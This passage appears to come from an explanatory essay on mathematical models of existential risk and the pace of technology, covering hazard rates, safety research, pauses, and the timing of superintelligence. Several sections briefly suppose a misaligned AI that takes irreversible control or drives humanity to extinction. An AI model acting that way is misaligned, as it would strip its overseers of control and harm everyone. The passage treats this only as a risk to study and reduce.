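If the dangerous period lasts 50 centuries, humanity will almost certainly not reach the safe future, so the value of that future hardly matters. Thorstad compares this to a person with a 20 percent chance of dying each day, who should try hard to survive if the danger lasts only a weekend, but should enjoy the time left if it lasts a year, because they will almost certainly die whatever they do. A short dangerous period doesn't help much either if the risk then falls only to 1 in 100. For a 10 percent cut in risk to be worth even a hundred centuries, assuming the value of a century doesn't grow over time, the risk must fall from 20 percent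 to around 1 in 10,000 within a few centuries.

Thorstad doubts this will happen. People who think the risk is high usually blame powerful technology, and future technology will be more powerful still. The astronomer Carl Sagan, who popularised the idea of a time of perils, hoped that humanity would become wise enough to handle it, as does Ord. Thorstad replies that neither explains how wisdom would reduce risk by a factor of thousands. If all nations acted as one, for example, a government that now represents 5 percent of the world's people would have to consider twenty times as many. That might make it care twenty times as much about extinction, which is a big improvement but far short of a factor of thousands. Whether richer societies will buy enough safety depends on what drives the hazard.

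Settling other planets would protect humanity from asteroids and supervolcanoes, but these make up only a tiny part of the total risk, which Ord puts at 1 in 6 this century. A colony on Mars would offer much less protection from an engineered disease or a hostile artificial intelligence that could also travel there. Settlements many light years apart might be safer, but building them would take thousands of years. Thorstad's 2022 paper calls the time of perils "probably false", while the revised version finds the arguments for it inconclusive. Both conclusions leave out the important possibility that advanced AI might end the danger by managing the other risks, which Thorstad sets aside as too large a subject for the paper.

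### Risk per century and risk over all time

Thorstad also accuses other authors of confusing the risk in one century with the cumulative risk over the whole future. His main example is a 2013 calculation by Bostrom. If a billion people live on Earth at a time for a billion years, and each lives a hundred years, there will be 10¹⁶ lives. Bostrom concludes that reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point, or 10⁻⁸, is worth at least a hundred million lives.

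The multiplication is correct only if 10⁻⁸ is the change in the probability of surviving the entire billion years. At a constant risk per century, that probability reaches 10⁻⁸ only when the risk falls to about 1.8 in a million. (Thorstad's paper has 1.6.) If the risk starts at 20 percent, this seemingly tiny improvement requires cutting it by a factor of about a hundred thousand in every one of ten million centuries, and most of that reduction is beyond the control of anyone alive today.

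Thorstad is right that an author must state which probability changes, but how hard that change is to achieve depends on how the hazard varies over time. Suppose those who survive this century have a 1 in 1,000 chance of becoming safe for a billion years. Raising this century's survival by 0.001 percentage points then adds the full 10⁻⁸ to the chance of reaching that safety. If this century's risk is 20 percent, that requires cutting it by only 1 part in 20,000. Bostrom's figure is misleading if risk stays constant, but it can be reasonable if there is some chance of lasting safety.

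### When nobody knows the hazard rate

The most common reply to Thorstad is that a constant 20 percent risk implies far too much certainty. It gives humanity about a 10⁻⁹⁶⁹ chance of lasting a million years, and nobody has evidence for a number that small. A modeller who is unsure of the rate should calculate a survival curve for each possible rate and average the curves.

Suppose the hazard is constant, with even odds that it is 0.00223 or 0.00001 a year. The second rate is a risk of about 1 in 1,000 per century. The survival function is

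S(t) = ½ exp(−0.00223t) + ½ exp(−0.00001t)

The expected duration is half of 448 years plus half of 100,000, or about 50,000 years. Averaging the two rates first gives a hazard of 0.00112 a year and an expected duration of only about 900 years. Averaging the rates first fails because duration is 1/h, and when one rate is close to zero, the average of 1/h is much greater than 1 divided by the average h.

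The hazard of the averaged curve at time t is the average of the two rates, weighted by how probable each is given that a civilisation has survived until t.

| Year | Chance of surviving until then | Probability of the high rate, given survival | Effective hazard per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 50% | 0.00112 |
| 100 | 90% | 44% | 0.00100 |
| 500 | 66% | 25% | 0.00056 |
| 1,000 | 55% | 10% | 0.00023 |
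| 2,000 | 50% | 1% | 0.00004 |

By year 1,000 the effective hazard has fallen by about four fifths, although neither of the possible hazards has changed. A civilisation with the high rate would probably have ended by then, so one that still exists probably has the low rate. The fall reflects only what its people would have learned from surviving. If they have the high rate after all, they still face a 20 percent risk in the next century.

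The same effect applies to discount rates. Rendall notes that the economist Yew-Kwang Ng thought the Stern Review's extinction rate was at least ten times too high. If rates of 0.1 percent and 0.01 percent a year are equally likely, the effective hazard after 5,000 years has fallen to 0.011 percent a year, close to Ng's figure.

Thorstad has a good answer to this version of the argument. In the Simple Model, cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is worth fv at every constant rate, so it is also worth fv when nobody knows which rate is correct. If the rate is high, cutting the risk by a twentieth gains about 5 years. If the rate is low, this century's risk is only 0.1 percent, so the same cut raises the chance of survival by 0.005 percentage points and gains 0.00005 × 100,000 years, which is also 5 years. The action is therefore worth about 5 years, even though the expected future is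 50,000 years long.

Uncertainty makes a large difference when the danger is high now and only the later danger is uncertain, as in the earlier example with a 10 percent chance of complete safety. If the even odds apply only to the hazard after year 100, the same action gains roughly 500 years on average instead of 5. So Thorstad's critics need some probability of a time of perils. A chance that the risk has been low all along is enough only for projects that remove a fixed amount of risk regardless of the total.

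*The discount rate is not zero* (2022), a forum essay, argues for a constant long-run risk of 1 in 10,000 a year, which gives humanity an expected 8,200 more years. Its reasons are that old threats linger, people keep inventing new ones, and dangerous technology gets easier to obtain. In a reply, Carl Shulman says he thinks the risk will quite likely approach zero within a few centuries if civilisation survives. Cheap detection and sterilisation could stop engineered diseases, settlements in space could survive local disasters, and AI systems inspected by several states could enforce treaties for billions of years. Shulman puts the chance of reaching such a stable condition above 50 percent, which makes the future's expected length at least half of what certain safety would give. To arrive at a figure like 8,200 years, someone would have to be more than 99 percent sure that humanity will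 never reach that condition.

Shulman draws here on the economist Martin Weitzman, who showed that the lowest plausible discount rate determines the average rate over long periods. The high-rate cases soon contribute almost nothing to the total, so the value of the future shrinks by a fixed factor, the probability of the low rate, instead of by a factor that grows every century.

### Tarsney's comparison with public health

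Tarsney (2022), in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, tests how much depends on the long-run rate by comparing two ways to spend $1 million. Public health programmes would yield about 10,000 years of healthy life. Spending on existential risk would raise the probability that civilisation still exists in 1,000 years by a small amount, p. The value of the second option is

p × ∫ (value per year at t) × exp(−rt) dt

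where t = 0 is 1,000 years from now. The rate r covers later catastrophes that would undo the benefit. It also covers events that would make the benefit unnecessary, such as another civilisation arising to replace ours. The formula keeps p separate from r, so it doesn't have the cancellation that makes r irrelevant in the Simple Model.

Tarsney chooses most of the other numbers to be unfavourable to spending on existential risk. To estimate p, he supposes that all human labour over the next 1,000 years could raise the chance of survival by just one percentage point, and he credits $1 million with a proportional share of that, 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. In one version, people eventually settle the stars at a tenth of the speed of light, so value grows roughly with the cube of time. Spending on existential risk then beats public health if r is below about 0.000135 a year. In the other version, people never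 leave the Solar System, and r must be below 0.000000012. A stable civilisation could plausibly meet the first threshold, but the second is extremely demanding.

These thresholds are calculated as if r were known. Tarsney then allows for uncertainty by setting minimum probabilities that he thinks any reasonable person should accept. They include a 1 in 1,000 chance that humanity settles the stars and, if it does, a 1 in 1,000 chance that r is then no higher than one in a million a year. Together, these make spending on existential risk at least 47 times as good as spending on public health, even if spending on existential risk is worth almost nothing in every other case.

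Tarsney is uneasy about this result because it may depend on a tiny probability of an astronomical benefit. With the cautious numbers, most of the value could come from a combination of events with a probability of about 10⁻¹⁸ or less, though more optimistic numbers could raise that probability to 10⁻⁸ or more. Shulman's argument has less of this problem because it starts from a better than even chance of safety, but it requires much more confidence about what future technology will do.

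### How much probability the safe futures deserve

The dispute resumed in December 2025, when the blogger Bentham's Bulldog published *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*. The essay supposes only a 10 percent chance that near-zero risk is possible at all, and a 10 percent chance that humanity survives other dangers long enough to reach it. Thorstad's objections then reduce the value of preventing a catastrophe by a factor of 100, which hardly matters if the future could hold 10⁵² people, a figure from Bostrom. One commenter replied that this makes the case for reducing risk depend on a technology that can eliminate nearly all other dangers, and that people who don't believe in superintelligence have no reason to accept this.

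Thorstad replied the same month in *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)*. He objects that his critics assign a convenient probability to the time of perils without offering new evidence for it. Anyone can invent a scenario with enormous stakes, such as a future in which a dictator tortures everyone for a very long time, and most such scenarios deserve almost no probability because they exclude one another. The version of the time of perils that produces the largest values combines four claims: risk is now 10 to 20 percent per century, it will fall within a few centuries, it will fall by four or five orders of magnitude, and it will stay low for a million years or more without exception. Thorstad does not think it obvious that the combination deserves a probability near 1 percent, or even near 10⁻¹⁵. He adds that longtermists also assign convenient probabilities to claims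 about population size and ethics, and that the expected value falls again each time they do.

The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell, whom Thorstad also criticised, replied in the comments that his point was about expected value. A 1 percent chance of very high stakes is enough to make the stakes high on average, so showing that the arguments for a time of perils are inconclusive doesn't rule it out. Chappell is right about the logic, and Thorstad doesn't argue in his 2023 paper that the probability is negligible. But the probability does need evidence, as Thorstad says.

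In the running example, raising this century's survival by one percentage point is worth 2,000 times as much if a million years of safety follow as it is if the risk continues. The chance of safety therefore contributes as much as everything else once its probability reaches 1 in 2,000, or 1 in 2 million if safety would last a billion years. Thorstad's first claim, that risk is high now, shouldn't lower the probability of safety, because the Simple Model's pessimistic case already assumes it. The other three claims can also be partly true. Even if risk fell only to 1 in 1,000 per century after the first, the action would be worth 200 times the value the Simple Model gives.

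## Linking the hazard to technology, policy and the pace of change

The hazard curves so far depend only on the date. Such a curve can describe a time of perils, but it doesn't explain why the danger would end, and a government can't use it to judge whether faster or slower development would make humanity safer. In the running example, the hazard is 0.00223 a year for a century and zero after that. Suppose technology advances twice as fast. If the hazard comes from asteroids that nobody can deflect, the speed of technology makes no difference and the risk is still 20 percent. If it comes from living with dangerous technologies that humanity will eventually outgrow, the dangerous period lasts only 50 years and the risk falls to 10.6 percent. If it comes from a fixed series of dangerous inventions, the risk is again 20 percent, but humanity faces all of it within 50 years. All three explanations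 fit the same curve, so a modeller has to specify what drives the hazard before working out how a change of speed would affect the risk.

### State risk and transition risk

Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* introduced the distinction between state risk, which grows with time, and transition risk, which doesn't. The danger from asteroids is a state risk. Building the first superintelligent AI carries a transition risk if the danger depends on whether its designers get its goals right rather than on how long they take. Bostrom called transition risk "step risk", and *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Damon Binder, 2021) notes that the newer term is Ord's.

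Many technologies probably carry both state and transition hazards. Suppose a programme to develop one has a state hazard of 0.01 a month and a total transition hazard of 0.2, however long it runs. Over 18 months the cumulative hazard is 0.18 + 0.20 = 0.38, so the risk is 1 − exp(−0.38), or 31.6 percent. Extending the programme to 36 months doubles the cumulative state hazard but doesn't change the transition hazard.

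| Path | State part | Transition part | Cumulative hazard | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 months | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.38 | 31.6% |
| 36 months, no safety gain | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0.56 | 42.9% |
| 36 months, transition hazard halved | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.46 | 36.9% |
| 36 months, all hazard halved | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.28 | 24.4% |

Going slowly is therefore worse unless people use the extra time to make the programme safer. To break even, they have to remove about a third of all the hazard, or 90 percent of the transition hazard if their work makes only the transition safer.

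The timing of the delay also matters. Suppose the developers wait 18 months before building anything dangerous, while the state hazard is only 0.001 a month. The delay then adds 0.018 to the cumulative hazard instead of 0.18. If it also halves the transition hazard, the total risk is 25.8 percent, almost as low as in the last row of the table.

### Why speed reduces state risk

Trammell and Aschenbrenner turn this reasoning into a general model of technology and existential risk. In its simplest form, the hazard depends only on the level of technology, A, which rises without limit. Each level includes both dangers, such as a widespread ability to engineer diseases, and protections, such as vaccines, so the hazard, h(A), can rise or fall as A increases.

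To see what speed does, they add up the hazard over levels of technology instead of over years. If technology advances at a speed of A′ levels a year, it spends 1/A′ years at each level, and so

H = ∫ h(A) × (1/A′) dA

with the integral running over every level from today's upwards. Humanity passes through the same levels at any speed. Moving faster only reduces the time spent at each, so doubling the speed over some range of technology halves the cumulative hazard from that range.

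If the cumulative hazard over the whole future is finite, any acceleration reduces it and raises the probability of surviving forever. If it is infinite, catastrophe is certain, and a temporary acceleration can't make that worse. A permanent acceleration might make survival possible. For example, if the hazard is inversely proportional to the level of technology, the cumulative hazard is infinite when technology grows linearly but finite when it grows with the square of time.

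Stagnation is the worst choice in this model because it fixes the hazard at some positive level for ever. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a disaster that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The hazard was perhaps much lower then, but people would have to live through the past century's nuclear standoffs and biological dangers again, and after enough repetitions one of them would presumably end in catastrophe. A leap forward can raise the hazard immediately, and so look reckless at the time, but it removes part of the hazard curve that humanity would otherwise have had to live through.

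These results are about whether a catastrophe ever happens, and they can mislead anyone who also cares when it happens. In the earlier example of a rising hazard, which starts at 0.00223 a year and doubles every century, humanity can expect to last 170 more years. If technology drives the increase, that figure drops to 119 years if technology advances twice as fast, and rises to 448 if it stops advancing. The probability of lasting for ever is zero in all three cases. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that acceleration can shorten civilisation's life expectancy when catastrophe is certain anyway.

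### How the hazard changes Ord's result

Ord reached a less favourable conclusion about speed by treating the end of humanity as a date. The earlier calculation for a one-year advancement assumed that this date stays fixed. But progress may cause the end, for instance if some future weapon makes extinction inevitable soon after its invention. Bringing all progress forward by a year then brings the end forward by a year too. Humanity goes through the same history with the first year missing, so the advancement does harm. A supervolcano and the death of the sun are among Ord's examples of ends with a fixed date, while nuclear war and resource exhaustion are ends that progress can bring forward.

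If advancing progress by a year also brings the end date forward by a year, humanity loses one year at the present level of value, v₀. If the end date is fixed, humanity still loses that year but gains one at the final level. Let q be the probability that the end date moves. The expected value of the advancement is then (1 − q) times the value of a final year, minus v₀. If a final year is ten times as valuable as a present one, advancing progress has positive expected value if q is below 90 percent.

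Ord lists a hazard curve that depends partly on progress among the improvements his analysis needs, and such a curve can reverse the harmful result. Let V₁ be the expected value of the future for a civilisation that has just reached next year's level of technology. A one-year leap takes humanity straight there. It gives up one present year but also skips that year's hazard, h, so its value is approximately

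hV₁ − v₀

If a century with a hazard of 0.00223 a year is followed by a million years of safety, V₁ is about 800,000 present years, and the leap is worth nearly 1,800 present years. If the hazard stays constant for ever, V₁ is 1/h, and the leap is worth nothing. In the example where the hazard doubles every century, the leap loses about 0.6 of a year. So Ord's negative result holds if technology keeps making the world more dangerous, but not if a much safer period lies ahead. Trammell and Aschenbrenner credit Ord, and Bostrom before him, with noting informally that speed helps when only the level of technology drives the hazard.

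### When the safeguards don't speed up too

The argument for speed assumes that everything affecting the hazard accelerates together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample. Let the hazard be the product of a dangerous technology, A, and a safety factor, x, which improves on its own schedule:

h(t) = A(t) × x(t), with x(t) = (1 + t)⁻² and A(t) = (1 + t)ᵏ

If k is below 1, the cumulative hazard is finite. With k = ½, it is 2, which leaves a 13.5 percent chance of surviving for ever. If the dangerous technology advances faster, with k = 1.5, while the safeguards keep to their old schedule, the hazard is (1 + t)^(−½). It still falls towards zero, but so slowly that the cumulative hazard is infinite and catastrophe becomes certain.

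In the example, the safeguards keep improving at the same rate as before, but the danger grows faster than they do. The argument therefore doesn't support speeding up a technology such as virus engineering unless vaccines and detection keep pace. Ord argues that if advancing all progress is bad but advancing some parts of it is good, then advancing the other parts must be even worse.

### Why a richer society might become safer

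So far the model gives no reason to expect the hazard to fall. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's reason is that people will pay more for safety as they get richer, which is the possibility the argument with Thorstad left open. In their second model, technology determines the most that a society could consume. A planner lets people consume a fraction x of it and gives up the rest for safety, by paying for pandemic detection, for example, or by banning a profitable but dangerous process. The hazard is

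h = cAᵅxᵝ, with β > α > 0 and β > 1

where c is a constant. For any given x, better technology means more danger. Because β is greater than α, however, a society that held its consumption constant and put all its growth into safety would see the hazard fall. Without that condition, catastrophe would be unavoidable unless consumption fell to zero.

At first the planner gives up no consumption for safety, so the hazard rises with technology. People are poor enough that extra consumption is worth a lot to them, and the future they would be protecting is worth less than it will be later. Once they are richer, extra consumption adds little and the future is worth more, so the planner gives up a growing share of consumption for safety. The hazard peaks and then declines. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this an existential risk Kuznets curve, after the curve on which pollution rises and then falls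 as a country develops.

Whether the decline is fast enough depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Under the best policy, the benefit of consuming 1 percent more equals the expected loss from the added danger. The benefit is proportional to C^(1−γ), where C is consumption, and the loss is proportional to the hazard multiplied by the value of civilisation's future. If γ is greater than 1, the benefit shrinks as people get richer while the value of the future approaches a ceiling, so the hazard must shrink too. It eventually falls exponentially, which gives humanity a positive chance of never destroying itself. If γ is 1 or less, the hazard levels off or falls too slowly, and catastrophe is certain. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite several economic studies that put γ above 1.

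They illustrate the result with a simulation that starts in 1949, in which the hazard is 0.1 percent a year today and peaks about 25 years from now. The chance of surviving forever in the simulation is about 65 percent. A sudden ten-year leap in technology today would lower the cumulative hazard by 0.011 and raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage points. These figures are not forecasts. They took today's hazard from the Stern Review and chose α and β partly to make the rise and fall easy to see on a graph.

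In this model, slow growth can be as fatal as no growth. If technology grew as a power of time instead of exponentially, the exponent would have to exceed five, under the simulation's values, for humanity to have any chance of surviving forever. Expecting faster growth also reduces risk now, because a more valuable future gives the planner a reason to set stricter policy today. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* explains Aschenbrenner's 2020 model, an earlier version of the same idea. In that model, growth makes each year more dangerous until people are rich enough to spend heavily on safety, but faster growth gets them there after fewer dangerous years.

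The result requires a planner who weighs the danger correctly and can act on it. The planner doesn't have to care much about the distant future, which the simulation discounts at 2 percent a year. Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley argue that actual policy on existential risk is far from optimal even at an ordinary discount rate. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite them and accept that bad policy can weaken or reverse the result. They also stress that they aren't arguing against regulation. In their model, speed lowers the risk largely because it brings strict regulation sooner.

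### When the danger lies in the act of discovery

For transition risk, the effect of speed depends on what happens when several dangerous steps overlap. Trammell and Aschenbrenner make the hazard proportional to the speed of development raised to a power, ζ. If policy doesn't change, multiplying the speed by some number multiplies the cumulative hazard by that number to the power ζ − 1. For a stretch of development that carries a 20 percent risk at the present speed, doubling the speed has these effects:

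| ζ | Meaning | Risk at double speed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Pure state risk | 10.6% |
| ½ | Overlap makes each step safer | 14.6% |
| 1 | Each step carries a fixed risk | 20% |
| 2 | Overlap makes each step more dangerous | 36% |

Earlier models by the economist Charles Jones, including one of AI, correspond to ζ = 1. In those models, stopping for good can save humanity by avoiding the later steps, but reaching the same steps sooner does not change humanity's chance of survival.

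A good planner responds to faster development with more safety, which makes it more likely that speed helps. Once the planner is giving up some consumption, a brief acceleration lowers cumulative hazard if ζ is below 1 + β/(γ − 1), which is 5 with the simulation's β and γ. But this threshold depends on the assumption that one safety measure can protect against many simultaneous experiments at no extra cost. That is reasonable for monitoring wastewater for new diseases but wrong for safety equipment that every laboratory has to buy. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say the formula overstates the effect, and they conclude only that policy can make acceleration safer.

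In the December 2025 version of their paper, which combines the two kinds of risk, Trammell and Aschenbrenner now conclude that the growth rate that minimizes cumulative risk is typically positive "and may easily be high". Below that rate, faster growth makes people both richer and safer. They explain in a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business newsletter, that this safest rate may be finite because faster growth lowers state risk but raises transition risk if ζ is above 1. The safest rate is still above zero as long as there is any state risk.

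A positive best rate can be faster or slower than today's. Suppose ζ = 2, and that at today's speed state risk contributes 0.15 to the cumulative hazard and transition risk 0.05. At v times today's speed, the total is 0.15/v + 0.05v, which is lowest when v is about 1.7. If the two contributions are swapped, the total is lowest when v is about 0.6, and the world should slow down by roughly 40 percent. So the disagreement about speed depends on how much of the danger is state risk and how sharply transition risk rises with speed, both of which are inputs to the model.

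### A hazard that nobody can bring down

In *The Economics of p(doom)*, the economists Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner consider a future in which no planner can respond. They expect people to hand over more and more decisions to advanced AI because it is faster and cheaper, and they expect the handover to be irreversible. If the AI's goals conflict with human welfare, extinction might follow immediately, or it might come later, when the AI gains a new capability or a random event triggers a risk that has been growing unnoticed.

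In the mounting version, the hazard rises with consumption and humans have lost the power to reduce it, whereas in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's second model wealth eventually lowers the hazard because people spend it on safety. Growiec and Prettner expect the economy to grow at 20 to 30 percent a year after full automation. If that growth adds 0.0001 to the hazard each year, the risk of extinction is 12 percent over 50 years, 39 percent over 100 and 86 percent over 200.

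Growiec and Prettner compare this form of the hazard with others, including one that has an upper bound. If the hazard in the example stops rising at 0.005 a year, the risk over 200 years is 58 percent instead of 86. But the two curves are identical until the bound takes effect in year 50, so people living before then couldn't tell from their survival which one they were on. The chance of surviving forever is zero on both curves. Growiec and Prettner conclude that a planner would pay a great deal to reduce such risks, and might prefer not to build the technology if the risk can't be brought to zero, though that preference can change if the value of extra consumption has no upper limit.

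### Gan's model of an AI takeoff

The worked example left open how much safety people would gain from extra time. The economist Li Gan makes that the central unknown in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), which models the period between an AI that fully automates software engineering and one that outperforms the best human experts at almost every intellectual task. The catastrophe in the model is an irreversible loss of human control. A company divides its computing power among making its AI more capable, making it safer, and serving customers.

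The hazard combines the two kinds of risk and then reduces both according to a stock of safety knowledge, K:

hazard = (state hazard + transition hazard per step × speed) × exp(−K)

Adding 0.69 to K halves every later hazard, so knowledge gained early lowers the risk from every more powerful system that follows, provided it still applies to that system.

Most of the numbers come from a worked example in *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. The group says it is highly uncertain and offers the figures only for illustration. Gan assumed or fitted the remaining numbers.

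| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the period at full speed | 18 months | AI Futures Project's judgment |
| Risk at full speed | 75% | AI Futures Project's judgment |
| Risk under good regulation | 40% | AI Futures Project's judgment |
| Delay before a rival catches up | About 12 months | AI Futures Project's judgment |
| Growth of computing power | Doubles every 6 months | Gan's assumption |
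| Safety research at full speed | 5% of computing power | Gan's assumption |
| State risk as a share of the hazard at full speed | Half | Gan's assumption |
| Hazard in the upper half of the capability range | Three quarters of the total | Gan's assumption |
| Effect of a month's safety research | Removes 8.3% of later hazard | Fitted to the 40% figure |

The last row is the weakest because nobody has measured how productive safety research is. Gan instead supposes that the 40 percent results from a one-year pause at the start, with safety research continuing at its usual rate, and calculates how productive the research must have been.

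In Gan's main case, the company devotes all its computing power to safety for a year. By then its computing power has quadrupled, so it can repeat the original 18-month development path with an eighth of the total instead of half, and it uses the rest for safety. The accumulated safety knowledge divides the last system's hazard by about 114. The probability of catastrophe is 8 percent, compared with 75 percent at full speed. The 8 percent estimate assumes that safety research has only 69 percent of its fitted productivity. At the full fitted productivity, the probability is 2 percent. Customers get nothing for 30 months and lose 13 percent of the value they would have received over five years.

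The result depends heavily on early knowledge remaining useful. If half of it is lost as the systems become more capable, the plan can keep the hazard below Gan's limit only if research is more productive than the fitted figure. The size of the benefit also depends on the starting risk. In a companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) finds that a cheaper plan, which takes computing power only from customers, cuts a starting risk of 75 percent to 51 percent, and one of 25 percent to 14 percent. Gan describes these numbers as a conditional scenario, not as estimates.

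Slowing down without learning anything generally raises the risk, as it did in the worked example. Gan considers a rule that cuts capability research to 7.7 percent of computing power and lengthens the period from 18 months to 30. If safety research accomplishes nothing, the rule raises the risk by 5.4 percentage points. Forcing companies to do research with models that are 21 months old raises it by 16.8 points, because that rule adds most of the extra time near the end, when the systems are most dangerous.

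A one-year pause at the start is an exception because it lowers the risk by 4.7 points even if nobody learns anything. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so the company later moves through the dangerous levels faster. This result assumes that transition risk is proportional to speed (ζ = 1). If ζ is higher, the faster progress after the pause could cancel the benefit.

### Capping the risk per month

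The AI Futures Project prefers to limit the hazard itself. Outside assessors with the same access as employees would estimate how much existential risk each company's work creates, and the government could then require each company to keep that risk below 1 percent a month. The single-endpoint model can't represent this rule, because a danger that falls entirely at t = 0 has no monthly rate. A cap on the hazard would be harder to check than a cap on development speed or computing power, but it lets companies go faster when they can show that it is safe, and rewards them for choosing safer designs.

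The 1 percent figure comes from the 40 percent target. A 40 percent risk corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 0.511. Divided evenly among three companies over 18 months, this is 0.0095, or about 1 percent, per company per month. The AI Futures Project treats this as an average and would set the maximum higher, since the early months are probably safer than the later ones. It compares its threshold with the American aviation regulator's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, and calls its own "enormously high".

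A monthly cap on hazard doesn't limit the total risk unless the number of months is also limited, because a company can stay under the cap every month and still add risk by taking longer. If three companies each run a hazard of 0.01 a month, the total risk is 42 percent after 18 months and 59 percent after 30. Gan therefore combines a cap of about 1.6 percent a month for each of three companies with a deadline, requiring that no level of capability arrive more than a year late. At full speed, the companies would break the cap from month 13. No rule can satisfy both the cap and the deadline unless the productivity of safety research is at least 57 percent of the fitted figure.

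The cap also requires someone to measure the hazard. AI Futures Project warns that companies would pressure the assessors to find their systems safe, that a government could use such subjective judgments to punish a company it dislikes, and that a rule about near-term risk might not encourage long-term safety research. Existing outside assessments of AI companies don't include numerical estimates of risk, so there is no figure yet to compare with the cap.

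### The cost of waiting

Whoever sets the pace of development also has to decide which harms of delay to count. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, counts the deaths of people now alive, about 170,000 a day. He takes a person-affecting view, which considers only the interests of existing people, and supposes that a successful superintelligence would cut everyone's risk of death to that of a healthy 20-year-old. Average remaining life expectancy would then rise from 40 years to about 1,400. If the only alternative is never launching, launching now would give people a longer expected life as long as the risk of killing everyone is below 97 percent.

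When waiting can make the launch safer, the question is how long to wait. Let p be the risk of a failed launch, m₀ the present death rate and m₁ the rate after success. In Bostrom's basic model, another year of waiting increases expected lifespan only if it lowers p by more than about

m₀(1 − p) − m₁

With p at 20 percent, m₀ at 1/40 and m₁ at 1/1,400, a year of delay has to reduce the risk by about 1.9 percentage points to be worthwhile. Bostrom finds that the best delay is usually no more than a few years. It is longest when safety progress is neither very fast nor very slow, because very fast progress makes a long delay unnecessary and very slow progress means that waiting achieves too little. Discounting future years of life at 3 percent lengthens the best delay, and a better quality of life after success generally shortens it.

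If the aim is to keep humanity from an existential catastrophe, the death rate of individuals no longer matters, and the risk of waiting is the background hazard to civilisation. At the Stern Review's 0.1 percent a year, waiting another year is worthwhile if it lowers p by more than 0.08 percentage points, a threshold about 24 times lower. Binder's model makes the same trade-off, and the best time to launch is when the proportional growth rate of the chance of success no longer exceeds the background hazard. In an online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom says he had planned to analyse timing from this point of view as well, but left it for future work that "might never get done".

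For many combinations of assumptions, Bostrom recommends moving quickly to the capability and then pausing briefly before full deployment. The AI Futures Project also thinks time is most valuable late in the process, when AI systems can help with safety research. In Gan's main scenario, pausing early works better, because it protects every later step and the first systems are safe enough to live with during the pause. If safety research becomes three times as productive by the end of the period and half of the early knowledge is lost, the best start for a one-year pause moves from the beginning to month 9. A pause starting then reduces the risk from 75 to 27 percent, compared with 30 percent for an immediate pause. A late pause also leaves people living with a more dangerous system while they work on safety. In Gan's main scenario, with safety research at its usual share of computing power,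 a pause that starts after month 15.9 of the 18 raises the total risk.

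## Including outcomes other than survival and extinction

The hazard models described so far end with the first catastrophe and give everything after it one fixed value, usually zero. This suits extinction, but not a nuclear war after which the survivors rebuild within 500 years, a world government that keeps people powerless for ever, or a civilisation that gradually loses what made it valuable without any catastrophe.

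In *The Future of Humanity* (2009), Bostrom sorts the possibilities into four families: extinction; recurrent collapse, in which civilisation keeps falling and rebuilding; a plateau, in which technology levels off near or somewhat above today's level and stays there; and posthumanity, in which technology or economic growth radically changes the human condition. Baum and colleagues (2019), in *Long-term trajectories of human civilization*, distinguish four types of trajectory: status quo, catastrophe, technological transformation, and astronomical, in which civilisation spreads beyond Earth. They think the status quo is unlikely to persist into the distant future. A civilisation can follow several of these paths in turn, for instance by collapsing, recovering and then settling other planets.

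Recurrent collapse would probably end eventually, because it could continue for ever only if something brought down every advanced civilisation without ever killing everyone. Bostrom points out that if each cycle has some chance of ending in extinction or in a breakthrough to posthumanity, the pattern will end with probability one, unless that chance shrinks towards zero fast enough. The same condition determines whether a falling hazard leaves any chance of permanent survival. A plateau could last longer, because a very stable political system with strong powers of surveillance might stop change altogether.

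### Building a multi-state model

In a multi-state model, civilisation can move between several states, with a rate for each move. The modeller chooses the states, decides which are absorbing, sets the rates and gives each state a value. The example below has four states and uses invented probabilities per century. "Permanent loss" covers extinction and every other existential catastrophe.

| From | To present state | To collapse | To permanent loss | To lasting security |
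|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present state | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Collapse | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Permanent loss | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Lasting security | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The last two states are absorbing, so every history eventually ends in one of them. Let a be the chance of eventually reaching security from the present state, and c the chance from collapse. Each must equal the average of the chances after one more century:

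a = 0.08 + 0.80a + 0.10c

c = 0.50a + 0.40c

The second equation gives c = (5/6)a, because a civilisation that leaves the collapsed state recovers five times out of six. Putting this into the first equation gives a = 0.69 and c = 0.57.

Treating collapse as the end sets c to zero and gives a = 0.08/0.20, or 0.40. Ignoring collapse gives 0.08/0.10, or 0.80. The first answer is much too low because it leaves out every history in which civilisation collapses, recovers and later becomes secure.

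Following the probabilities forward one century at a time gives the timing:

| Centuries from now | Present state | Collapse | Permanent loss | Lasting security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 10% | 2% | 8% |
| 5 | 49% | 10% | 12% | 29% |
| 10 | 29% | 6% | 20% | 45% |
| 20 | 10% | 2% | 27% | 60% |
| 50 | 0.4% | 0.1% | 31% | 68% |
| Eventually | 0% | 0% | 31% | 69% |

The average wait for a final outcome is ten centuries, of which civilisation spends about 1.4 in collapse.

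Suppose security is worth V and permanent loss is worth nothing, ignoring the comparatively small value of the centuries before either. The future is then worth 0.69V from the present state and 0.57V from collapse, so a collapse destroys a sixth of its expected value. If permanent loss is instead a tyranny worth −V, the two figures fall to 0.37V and 0.14V, and a collapse destroys more than three fifths. How bad a collapse is therefore depends heavily on how bad permanent loss would be, even though a collapse may not lead to it.

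Rearranging the equations also separates the routes to permanent loss:

a = 0.08/(0.08 + 0.02 + 0.10 × 1/6)

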